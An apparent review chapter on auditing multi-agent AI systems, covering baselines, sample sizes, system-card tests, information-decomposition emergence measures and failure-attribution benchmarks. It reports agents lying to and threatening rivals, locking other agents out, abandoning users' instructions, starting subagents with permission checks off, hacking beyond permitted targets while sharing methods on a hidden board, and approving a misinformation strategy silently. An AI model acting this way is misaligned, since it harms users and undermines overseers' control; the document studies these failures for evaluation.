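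Some baselines need no language model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned that this might happen. The researchers compared the agent with two simple policies. One was to trust every report, and the other was to ignore the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. The difference in accuracy between these policies is how much an agent could gain by working out whom to trust. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. Because the scouts follow a script, the experiment can measure how one agent responds to lies but not how a false belief spreads through a group.

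### Conflicts that one agent cannot have

In Anthropic's experiment with contradictory orders to rewrite a program in different languages, one agent with one order would have had no rivals to sabotage. More informative baselines are possible:

- One agent receives all three orders. If it asks the user which language to use, the model can recognise the contradiction, and the trouble comes from dividing the orders.
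- One agent receives one order, and ordinary software keeps undoing its work. If it turns hostile anyway, the cause is obstruction, whether or not another agent is responsible.
- Three agents receive the same order. If they still fight, the cause is probably the shared server rather than the contradiction.

The published comparison is only between models, so it is weak evidence that groups are more hostile than individuals.

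The results also depend on what counts as a good ending. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The 98% of runs that Mythos 5 ended in a truce include some in which an agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. An auditor checking whether an agent ever takes hostile action would count those runs as failures and report a lower success rate.

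A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust.

### AI organisations and ethical conduct

Shen and colleagues took more care over the baseline when they compared "AI organisations" with single agents. In 10 of their 12 tasks, agents with roles such as research director and cost analyst exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. Each task was based on a case in which US regulators had taken action against a company. For example, one client wanted to increase a regional bank's profits, and the task was based on Countrywide Financial, which had increased its own profits through discriminatory lending.

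Playing a business consultant might by itself make a model less scrupulous. To control for this, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the organisation's roles and told it to simulate their deliberations before writing. In the two software tasks, they let the single agent work for more rounds.

A language model graded the proposals against Claude's constitution, a published statement of how Claude should behave. With Opus 4.1, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the organisations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Refusals explain some of this gap, because an agent that declined the task received a perfect ethics score. Refusing had less effect in an organisation, where the other agents carried on with the task and stopped emailing the colleague who refused. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals on a scale from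 0 to 1, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38.

Shen and colleagues did not compare the organisations with the same agents working separately. This matters because an organisation explores more ideas than one agent does, and picking the most profitable of many ideas may mean picking a less ethical one, even if the agents don't influence one another. An auditor can check for this by running the single agent many times and keeping only its most profitable answer. Shen and colleagues did part of this check by running a bank task 15 times and a hospital task 50 times with each arrangement. The most profitable and least ethical solutions still came from organisations, so more attempts are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

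The traces also show interaction affecting the agents' behaviour. In a task to recommend news articles, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had already written a more balanced version, but approved the new one without mentioning the difference.

Repeating the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5, gave mixed results. This table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

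| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model raised the scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap between them did not shrink. A developer would need to test both arrangements on both models to see this. One who tested only organisations would have seen their scores improve and might have thought that the problem with groups was shrinking.

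Sonnet 4 had a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no consistent gap. GPT-5-mini was a poor test because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format. The researchers also sampled 90 organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that their structure made little difference. All these models are well behind those on sale in late 2026, so the study shows that a gap can exist, but not how large it is now.

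### How many runs, and how realistic

An auditor should count runs, rather than agents, as independent observations. If 45 agents read the same forum, one early post may have influenced them all.

An auditor can rule out very little from a few runs. If a group completes 15 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 50 clean runs the upper limit is about 6%, and after 400 it is below 1%. Comparisons need even more runs. To have a good chance of telling a failure rate of 10% from one of 20%, an auditor needs about 200 runs of the group and another 200 of the baseline. At 27 million tokens a run, as in the search for security flaws, the group's 200 runs alone would use 5.4 billion tokens.

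Smaller groups cost less to run, but they may behave differently from larger ones. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. The larger groups merged a smaller fraction of their proposed code changes into the shared program. The fraction fell steeply with group size for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 proposals respectively and closed few of them. An auditor who tested only groups of ten would have underestimated how much proposed work the larger groups left unmerged.

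The same experiment shows why relying on one measure is risky. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but did so by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its work. A group whose members barely interact will resemble the same agents run without contact, so its good results are little evidence of how the agents would handle shared work.

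Laboratory groups differ from real ones in other ways. Most of these experiments used copies of one model with similar starting instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. Shen and colleagues note that real consultancy and software projects involve far more documents. The experiment with contradictory orders is arguably more realistic, because its designers based it on behaviour they had seen in a deployed system.

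The baseline should be realistic too. If a company would otherwise give the work to one agent with access to every file, that agent is the right comparison. If the alternative is several agents that cannot see one another's work, a result for one well-informed agent won't help the company decide.

### Multi-agent tests in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in these cards. The card for Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of multi-agent capability, and other cards used Vending-Bench Arena, in which models run competing businesses. Vending-Bench Arena had already proved useful by revealing that some Claude models lied to and threatened rivals. This stopped with Opus 4.8, after the developer removed training on business tasks and on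 resisting hostile agents.

Newer cards contain somewhat more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, devotes about five of its more than 200 pages to multi-agent tests. These are all in the chapter on capabilities, and the alignment assessment has no section on groups. However, Anthropic did report from monitoring its own staff's use of the model that, in very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 started subagents with their permission checks switched off. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced broader alignment tests, with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but did not list any tests of groups.

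The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seems to go further. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, lists "The Anti-Swarm" among its alignment topics. This suggests that the developer had begun to treat group behaviour as a matter of alignment as well as capability.

After its agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI designed a new test for GPT-6 Astra. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. As OpenAI describes it, the test concerns one model at a time. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Anderson, the agents shared attack methods on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing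 the same. An agent that stays within its limits when working alone might not do so after reading such a board. A tester could check this by running the same task twice, once with an empty board and once with messages from agents that appear to have succeeded by cheating.

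## Measuring information that the agents carry only jointly

In Anthropic's hiring decisions, the researchers had divided the facts among the agents, so they knew which ones the agents held only jointly. An auditor of a working system usually has only a record of what each agent did and how each run ended. Information theory can be used to calculate, from such records, whether any one agent's behaviour predicts the outcome or whether it takes several agents' behaviour together. Some researchers define emergence by the result of this calculation, which is different from Bedau's question of whether anyone could work out the outcome without a simulation.

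### Information in bits

To have information about an outcome is to be less uncertain about it. If a yes-or-no outcome has probability p, our uncertainty about it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. This is 1 bit when both results are equally likely, 0.81 bits when one of them has a 75% chance, and 0 when we already know the result. The mutual information between an agent's action X and an outcome Y is the average amount by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y:

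I(X; Y) = uncertainty about Y − average uncertainty about Y once we know X.

Suppose half of a company's software releases fail, and an agent issues a warning before half of them. If the warnings are always right, they carry 1 bit of information about the outcome. If the agent is right three times in four, whether or not it warns, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the warnings carry 0.19 bits. If the agent is always wrong, its warnings also carry 1 bit, because anyone who knew its record could predict the opposite. Mutual information therefore measures how well an action predicts an outcome, but does not show that the action caused it.

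### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Suppose two agents, A and B, each write half of a program, and each tosses a coin to decide whether dates put the day or the month first. The merged program fails exactly when their formats differ. Given only A's format, the chance of failure is still 50%, so A's choice carries 0 bits about the outcome. The same is true of B's. Together the two choices carry 1 bit, because they determine whether the program fails. Logicians call this kind of rule an exclusive-or.

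In a different company, both agents copy their date format from the same settings file, and the program fails whenever the file puts the month first. If half of all settings files put the month first, each agent's format carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. The two formats together also carry only 1 bit, because B's format adds nothing to A's.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate these cases, now called partial information decomposition. It divides the information that two agents carry about an outcome into four parts: redundancy R, which each agent carries by itself; unique information U for each agent, which the other lacks; and synergy S, which the agents carry only jointly. The parts must satisfy three equations:

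I(A; Y) = R + U(A)

I(B; Y) = R + U(B)

I(A, B; Y) = R + U(A) + U(B) + S

If no part can be negative, the coin-tossing agents have 1 bit of synergy and nothing else, and the copying agents have 1 bit of redundancy and nothing else. This table adds two more cases.

| What decides the outcome | A alone | B alone | Both | Both minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two independent choices differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
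| One setting that both agents copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A's choice only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether both agents approve (each does so half the time) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | +0.19 |

*Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (Sevostianov and Feinerman, 2024) points out that the last column always equals synergy minus redundancy, so a zero there could mean that the agents have neither or equal amounts of both.

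### A score for groups that change over time

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, extended this idea to systems that change from step to step. They choose a signal V that describes the whole group, such as whether the two date formats match, and ask how well it predicts its own next value. From this they subtract what each part's current state X predicts about that value. The result is a practical emergence score:

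Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(X now; V next) over all the parts.

Suppose the coin-tossing agents choose afresh for every release, but in each run they either always match or always differ, and they match in half of the runs. The signal then carries 1 bit about its own future, and neither agent's format carries any information about it, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. For the copying agents, let the signal be the setting, which never changes during a run. The signal again carries 1 bit about its future, but so does each agent's format, so the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 with two agents and would be −9 with ten.

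A positive score is enough to establish synergy, as Rosas and colleagues proved, but a negative score does not rule it out. For example, suppose the two coin-tossing agents and a third agent also all copy a currency from a settings file, and the signal records both the currency and whether the first two agents' date formats match. The signal carries 2 bits about its future. Each agent carries 1 bit, about the currency, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1. The group still has 1 bit of synergy about the dates, but the score is negative because it subtracts the redundant currency bit once for each agent.

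*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back what the score has subtracted too many times. If all n parts share some information, the score subtracts it n times instead of once, so the correction adds it back n − 1 times. The score then changes from −1 to +1 in the currency example and from −1 to 0 for the two copying agents, which is right in both cases. For a school of ten real fish, with the centre of the school as the signal, the correction raised the score from −0.01 to 0.98.

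The correction can also change which system looks more emergent. In a simulation of ten birds, the original score was highest for a loose flock and negative for a rigid one. With the full correction, the rigid flock scored higher than the loose one. An auditor ranking groups by emergence could therefore get opposite rankings from two versions of the score.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to a guessing game. Each of ten GPT-4.1 agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not know the group's size or what the others guessed.

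Each agent is prompted to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. If all ten do so, their guesses move together and the total alternates between too high and too low, unless the hidden number is divisible by ten. The group can win reliably only if some agents guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition received only the rules and the advice about midpoints. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents received personas and were also told to think about what others might guess and to complement them. The conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups won.

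To calculate the emergence score, Riedl used the gap between the group's total and the hidden number as the signal. Each agent's state was the gap between its guess and an equal share of the hidden number. Riedl then sorted all these values into "high" and "low".

Any such calculation is unreliable on short runs, because even random data then appear to contain information. Riedl also used a pairwise test, which measures the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. If guesses are sorted into two categories, there are 16 possible combinations of two agents' current and next guesses. Ten rounds contain only nine transitions, so at least seven combinations never occur, and their absence looks like a pattern even when the guesses are random.

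Riedl therefore compared each run with shuffled versions of itself. One kind of shuffle cut the run into short blocks of rounds and rearranged them, which kept the agents' guesses in each round together but broke most of the links between rounds. Another swapped guesses between agents within each round, which left every total unchanged but meant that an agent that had always guessed low no longer did. A real run passes the test at the usual 0.05 level if it scores higher than at least 95% of its shuffled versions.

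### Few groups passed, but the pooled result was strong

About 3.5% of the groups, or roughly 21 out of 600, passed the test on the emergence score. If the groups had no synergy and the test were exact, about 30 should have passed by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the groups, the result was significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶).

These two results are compatible. Riedl pooled the groups with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over all the groups' p-values. If each of the 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the sum would be about 1,930. By chance alone, it would be about 1,200, give or take 50. Many weak signals can therefore add up to strong evidence about groups in general. The signals here were weak, with the median group scoring only 0.07 bits after Riedl removed trends over time and subtracted the typical shuffled score.

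An auditor usually has only one system to judge, not 600 copies. Riedl's experiment suggests that testing a single short run would almost never detect this kind of synergy, even if the pooled result is correct.

The pooled result might also be wrong. Fisher's method assumes that, without synergy, each group's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A result from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, casts doubt on this. A similar share of its groups (3.3%) passed, but the pooled p-value was 1.000. If the test were sound and there were no synergy, a value that close to 1 would be as surprising as one that close to 0. It probably arose because most of these groups got stuck swinging between too high and too low. Agents that swing together are redundant, which lowers the score of the real run, while shuffling breaks up the swings. The shuffled runs are therefore a baseline for groups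 without any regularity over time, not for groups without synergy.

GPT-4.1 groups may have had the opposite problem. Agents that respond separately to the same "too high" message make the group's next total predictable even if none of them takes the others into account. To allow for this, Riedl simulated agents that mechanically follow the midpoint rule and removed the behaviour those agents would have shown. This reversed the results in a version of the pairwise test with three categories instead of two. The table shows the p-value for each condition.

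| Condition | After removing each agent's trend over time | After removing what mechanical agents would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona, told to think about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl argues that the mechanical agents are the stricter baseline and that only the groups told to think about others went beyond following feedback. That reading is reasonable, but in this version of the test it rests on just one of the three p-values, 0.025. It also implies that the strong results for the other two conditions in the first column were not evidence of coordination.

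Riedl also found that neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (an interaction of β = 0.24, p = 0.014). Each extra unit of redundancy made synergy's effect on the odds of winning 27% more favourable. This fits the game, in which agents have to work towards the same goal while playing different roles. However, Riedl randomly assigned the prompts but not the levels of synergy, so something else may have produced both the synergy and the wins. A test of whether the instruction to think about others helped groups by increasing their synergy just missed significance (p = 0.053).

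The experiment used one artificial game, and all of its models are well behind those of late 2026, so it is better evidence about how the measurements behave than about how current agents behave.

### The case for a common definition

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely. One researcher may mean that a group beat its best member, another that two components of a neural network interact, and a third that people do better with an AI's help. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare these claims or show that one is wrong. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

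Riedl and Rosas apply this definition to components inside a language model, to groups of agents and to people working with AI. In one study of people working with AI, the AI's help improved their answers even on questions it could not solve alone. The AI's own answers to those questions carried almost no information about the correct ones, so Riedl and Rosas conclude that the gain came from synergy. They count it as synergy even if the AI only drew out something the person already knew, which is broader than the usual meaning of the word.

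They see decomposition mainly as a way to state what simpler measures capture. They accept that a full decomposition is often impossible, and they do not want researchers to stop using the simpler measures. They also ask researchers to report their choice of parts, outcome, time step and redundancy measure, to try alternatives, and to check their software on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or and the two copies.

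The reporting rules are the most convincing part of the proposal. Riedl published his pairwise results with both baselines, and only because of that can we see that the results depend on which baseline is used. The definition is harder to defend because the decomposition behind it is still disputed.

### Disputes about redundancy

The three equations for two agents contain four unknowns. The rule that no part can be negative determines the unknowns in the extreme cases, but in general we also need a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it by finding, for each possible outcome, the smallest amount of information that any agent provides about it, and then averaging these amounts. For the payment that needs two approvals, this gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas describe another measure, the most that an announcement could reveal about the payment without revealing anything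 about either agent's vote. The best such announcement is whether the two votes match, and it gives only 0.31 bits.

Williams and Beer's definition can also give positive synergy for unrelated agents. Suppose two agents each independently choose one of two date formats at random and keep it for the next release. Each agent's choice carries 1 bit about the pair of formats in that release, because it determines that agent's own format. Together the choices carry 2 bits. The definition compares only the amounts of information, not their content, so it counts these two different bits as 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then require 1 bit of synergy to bring the total to 2. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticised the definition and proposed a replacement.

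This matters for Riedl's pairwise test, which used Williams and Beer's definition to predict two agents' next guesses. Comparing the results with shuffled data removes the false synergy only if the shuffle preserves each agent's own habits.

As a check, Riedl repeated some analyses with a simpler definition, under which redundancy is the information about Y that the less informative agent carries. Riedl calls this conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But the equations give S = I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y) + R, so overestimating redundancy (R) also overestimates synergy (S). The check is therefore not conservative for the reason he gives. Its effect on the final comparison is unclear, because the same overestimate occurs in the shuffled data.

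A better definition may not settle the matter. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that no definition can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: no part is negative, relabelling the data makes no difference, and the information about a pair of outcomes equals the information about one plus the information about the other given the first.

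With three or more agents, the parts of the information can add up to more than the total. Suppose A and B each toss a coin and C reports whether the results differ. The three results together contain 2 bits, because any two of them determine the third. We can learn A's result either from A alone or from B and C together, so 1 bit is available in both ways. The same is true of B's result and of C's, which makes 3 bits in a system that contains only 2. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) goes further and constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals, so no formula can recover the total from the parts in both.

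Riedl and Rosas reply that many of the rival measures agree in practice and that researchers should choose one to suit the problem. The uncorrected emergence score avoids the choice because it uses only ordinary mutual information. An auditor who needs a decomposition should calculate it with at least two measures and distrust any conclusion that depends on the measure used.

### Too many parts, and the wrong signal

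The number of terms in a full decomposition grows rapidly with the number of agents. There are 4 terms for two agents, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the calculation intractable for six or more agents. Riedl's groups had ten agents, so he examined pairs and sets of three and took the median.

Tests of small sets of agents can miss all of the information that a larger set carries jointly. Suppose ten agents each vote yes or no at random, and the program fails if the number of yes votes is odd. Even nine of the votes together carry no information about the outcome, so testing two or three agents at a time will find nothing. The emergence score can detect synergy among any number of agents, but only if the auditor chooses the right signal. An auditor who tracked whether a majority voted yes would miss a pattern in whether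 the number of yes votes was odd.

The choice of parts matters just as much. If the auditor treats the coin-tossing agents as a single part, that part carries the full bit of information about whether the formats will match next time. The score then falls from +1 to 0, even though the agents' behaviour has not changed.

Sorting data into categories can create synergy as well as hide it. If an auditor records only whether an agent's guess was high or low, the auditor loses some of what the exact guess would have predicted, so the score subtracts too little. Riedl acknowledges that using two categories may inflate synergy, and found that 5.8% of groups passed on the emergence score with three categories.

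### Causal emergence as a rival approach

The review *Emergence* (2025) discusses both the theory of Rosas and colleagues and a different one by Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Hoel and colleagues compare a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. For each description, the researcher imagines putting the system into every possible state equally often and calculates the mutual information between that state and the next, which they call effective information. If the coarser description has more effective information, the system shows causal emergence.

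Suppose a group of agents has eight possible states. In seven of them the agents are working, and the group moves at random among these seven. In the eighth, the agents have locked one another out and stay that way. The eight-state description has 0.54 bits of effective information. A description with two states, "working" and "locked out", has 1 bit, because each state perfectly predicts the next.

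The gain depends on how often we assume each state occurs. The detailed description puts the group in the locked-out state one time in eight, and the coarser one puts it there half the time. If we use one half for both, each description has exactly 1 bit, so the gain disappears. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the objection that no evidence favours giving every state equal weight. Rosas and colleagues add that the method may count transitions the system never makes, and that it requires exact knowledge of how the system moves between its detailed states. Nobody has such knowledge for a group of language-model agents.

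Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, respond to the charge that the result depends on one peculiar measure. They examined more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields and concluded that coarser descriptions can have stronger causes across them. Others have changed the theory, and later versions, according to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), also require the coarse description to predict the detailed states to a set accuracy, so that it cannot score well by leaving out too much. For now, the theory gives an auditor a reason to try a simpler description, but hardly a way to test one.

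### Synergy without contact, and harm without synergy

The agents that chose their date formats by coin toss had 1 bit of synergy about whether the program would fail, even though they never communicated or influenced each other. The synergy came from the step that merged their work. High synergy is therefore not evidence that agents are coordinating. An auditor who suspects coordination still has to compare the group with the same agents when they cannot interact.

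Synergy is not a sign of danger either. In the hiring decisions, the agents did badly because they failed to use what they knew jointly. Many harmful outcomes involve redundancy instead. When De Marzo and colleagues' agents became stuck in an opinion that they would not otherwise have held, almost any one agent's opinion was a good guide to the group's. Similarly, the behaviour of almost any one of the agents that flooded the job queue was probably a good guide to the behaviour of the rest, if they all polled at similar rates. Neither outcome necessarily counts as emergent under Riedl and Rosas's definition, but ordinary tests of single agents could have missed both.

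The measurements are more useful for deciding what a monitor has to read. If information about a harmful outcome is redundant, a monitor can check a few agents and ignore the rest, but if it is synergistic, checking every agent separately will not help. In McCullough's example of leaking agents, each agent's public post alone carries 0 bits about the secret, so a monitor has to read the two posts together to detect the leak.

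## Finding the responsible agent and step in a recorded failure

When a group of agents fails at a task, its developers usually want to know which agent to fix. Researchers call the search for that agent, and for the step at which it went wrong, failure attribution. Most of them use a definition that Zhang, Yin and colleagues proposed in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Under this definition, the decisive error is the earliest mistake in a failed run that meets one condition: if it were replaced with a correct action and the run continued from there, with every earlier step unchanged, the run would succeed. The agent that made this mistake is the responsible agent.

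### An order for 500 chairs

Suppose a user asks four agents which of three suppliers can deliver 500 chairs by 1 March at the lowest price. The agents recommend supplier B, which is the cheapest but cannot deliver until 10 March. The right answer is supplier A, the next cheapest.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for each supplier's price and delivery date | Nothing to correct |
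| 2 | Searcher | Misspells a supplier's name, finds nothing and tries again | No |
| 3 | Searcher | Copies B's delivery date as 10 February | Yes |
| 4 | Analyst | Chooses B, the cheapest supplier that seems to be on time | Nothing to correct |
| 5 | Checker | Approves B, skipping its required look at B's web page | Yes |
| 6 | Planner | Tells the user to order from B | Nothing to correct |

The misspelling is a harmless mistake. If the Searcher had copied the date correctly, the Analyst would have chosen A. If the Checker had opened B's page, it would have found the wrong date and sent the order back. Either correction would have prevented the failure, so the decisive error is the earlier one, at step 3. The failure only becomes visible at step 6, where the Planner passes on the wrong answer without making an error of its own.

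The result depends on which corrections we allow. If any improvement counted, step 1 would be decisive, because the Planner could have told the Searcher to check every date twice. The result also depends on what happens after the correction. In Zhang, Yin and colleagues' formal definition, later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, those adjustments would also repair the wrong date, so even the misspelling at step 2 would count as decisive. Later researchers have mostly let the other agents act as they normally would.

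### Asking a language model to read the log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also published Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for a single task. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each log.

The researchers then tested three ways for a language model, usually GPT-4o, to find the same agent and step:

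- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until only one step is left.

This table shows how often each method was right when the model did not know the correct answer to the task.

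| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log at once was the worst method for finding the step but the best for finding the agent, probably because a model has to see what all the agents did to compare them. On the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, all three methods were worse at finding the step than random guessing. Knowing the correct answer helped in most cases. Averaged over results with and without the correct answer, the best scores were 53.5% for the agent, from reading the whole log at once, and 14.2% for the step, from going step by step.

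The score for naming the right agent can overstate how well a method works. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. In the example, a model that stopped at the misspelling would correctly blame the Searcher, but for the wrong reason.

All three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the responsible step in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. They were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. On the Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even without trusting the explanation of any particular failure.

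### Labels from replays and planted faults

Labelling logs by hand is slow, so *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated it, using two methods to label more than 2,000 runs from six multi-agent systems.

One method is counterfactual replay of failed runs. A language model that has been given the right answer suggests a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model corrects the second step instead, and so on until a rerun succeeds. A second method starts with a successful run, corrupts one step at random and keeps the new run if it fails, so the researchers know which step contains the error.

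They trained a small model with 8 billion parameters on these runs and report that it beat large general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it was not given the correct answer, it found the responsible step in 20.7% of the Magentic-One logs and 37.3% of the generated ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on steps in the generated logs, at 38.8%.

The researchers also gave the model's explanations of failures to existing multi-agent systems before the systems tried again, which improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%. Feedback from GPT-4.1, using two standard self-correction methods, helped less and sometimes made the results worse. However, the systems received full explanations, so they may have benefited from good general advice even when an explanation identified the wrong step.

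Labels from replay can also be wrong by chance. A group that succeeds in 30% of its attempts will succeed in about 30% of reruns even if the correction makes no difference. Suppose the real error is at step 5 and the search tries each step once. The chance that at least one of the first four reruns succeeds by luck, causing the search to label the wrong step, is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. To avoid this, an auditor can rerun the episode many times from the same step, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates.

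The same comparison is useful when developers repair a run to test a suspected cause. The *DoVer* (2025) system does this by editing the lead agent's messages and continuing the run. It rescued 18–28% of failed Magentic-One runs and 49% of failures on mathematics problems in a different framework. Some of those runs might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the rescue rate alone cannot confirm the suspected causes.

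### What output logs leave out

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. In the example, such a log would show that the Searcher reported 10 February, but not whether it had misread B's page or the page itself was wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers cannot reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

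The TraceElephant dataset has full traces of 220 failed runs from three systems. Each trace includes the agents' prompts and tools, the code that connects them, everything each agent saw before it acted, and the results of its tool calls. The researchers who built it tested a GPT-4o agent that could look through a trace and open individual steps.

| What the investigating agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
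|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |

The full trace raised accuracy in identifying the responsible step by about three-quarters and the responsible agent by about a fifth. Missing inputs lowered accuracy more than a missing description of the system did. When the investigating agent could also rerun up to three suspected steps, its accuracy rose to 33% for steps and 67% for agents. These reruns stopped three steps after the correction, so they tested whether the agents' immediate behaviour improved but not whether the whole run would have succeeded.

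Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The investigating agent found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may not cause visible trouble until much later, when many other steps could also be the cause.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the first point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent has the job of catching another's mistakes, a mistake remains recoverable until that agent misses it. In the chair order, this makes step 5 decisive and the Checker responsible, whereas under Who&When's definition the Searcher is responsible. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) would also choose the Searcher, because it excludes later steps that only pass on or expose an existing error. Scores on these datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

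Which definition is better depends on the purpose. A developer who wants fewer copying errors should start with the Searcher. But an auditor who relies on the Checker as a safeguard needs to know that it failed, and always attributing failures to the earliest mistake will usually hide this.

### The strongest results of late 2026

In October 2026, Liao, Zhai and colleagues reported the highest step scores on Who&When so far, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method first finds the step where the failure becomes visible. It then works backwards through the steps whose information contributed to that result, and marks where each error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. The two searches produce at most four candidates, and a language model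 judges, without rerunning anything, which correction would have prevented the failure.

The method found the right step in 32.8% of the 58 Magentic-One logs and 50.0% of the 126 logs from generated systems. It found the right agent in 74.1% and 66.7%. The best earlier method found the right step in 29.3% and 45.6%, so the improvement on steps is two Magentic-One logs and five or six logs from generated systems.

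These results are from GPT-4o, which is very old by late 2026, but the method did worse with three newer open models. The researchers may have tuned their prompts to GPT-4o, so it is unclear how well the method would work with the best current models.

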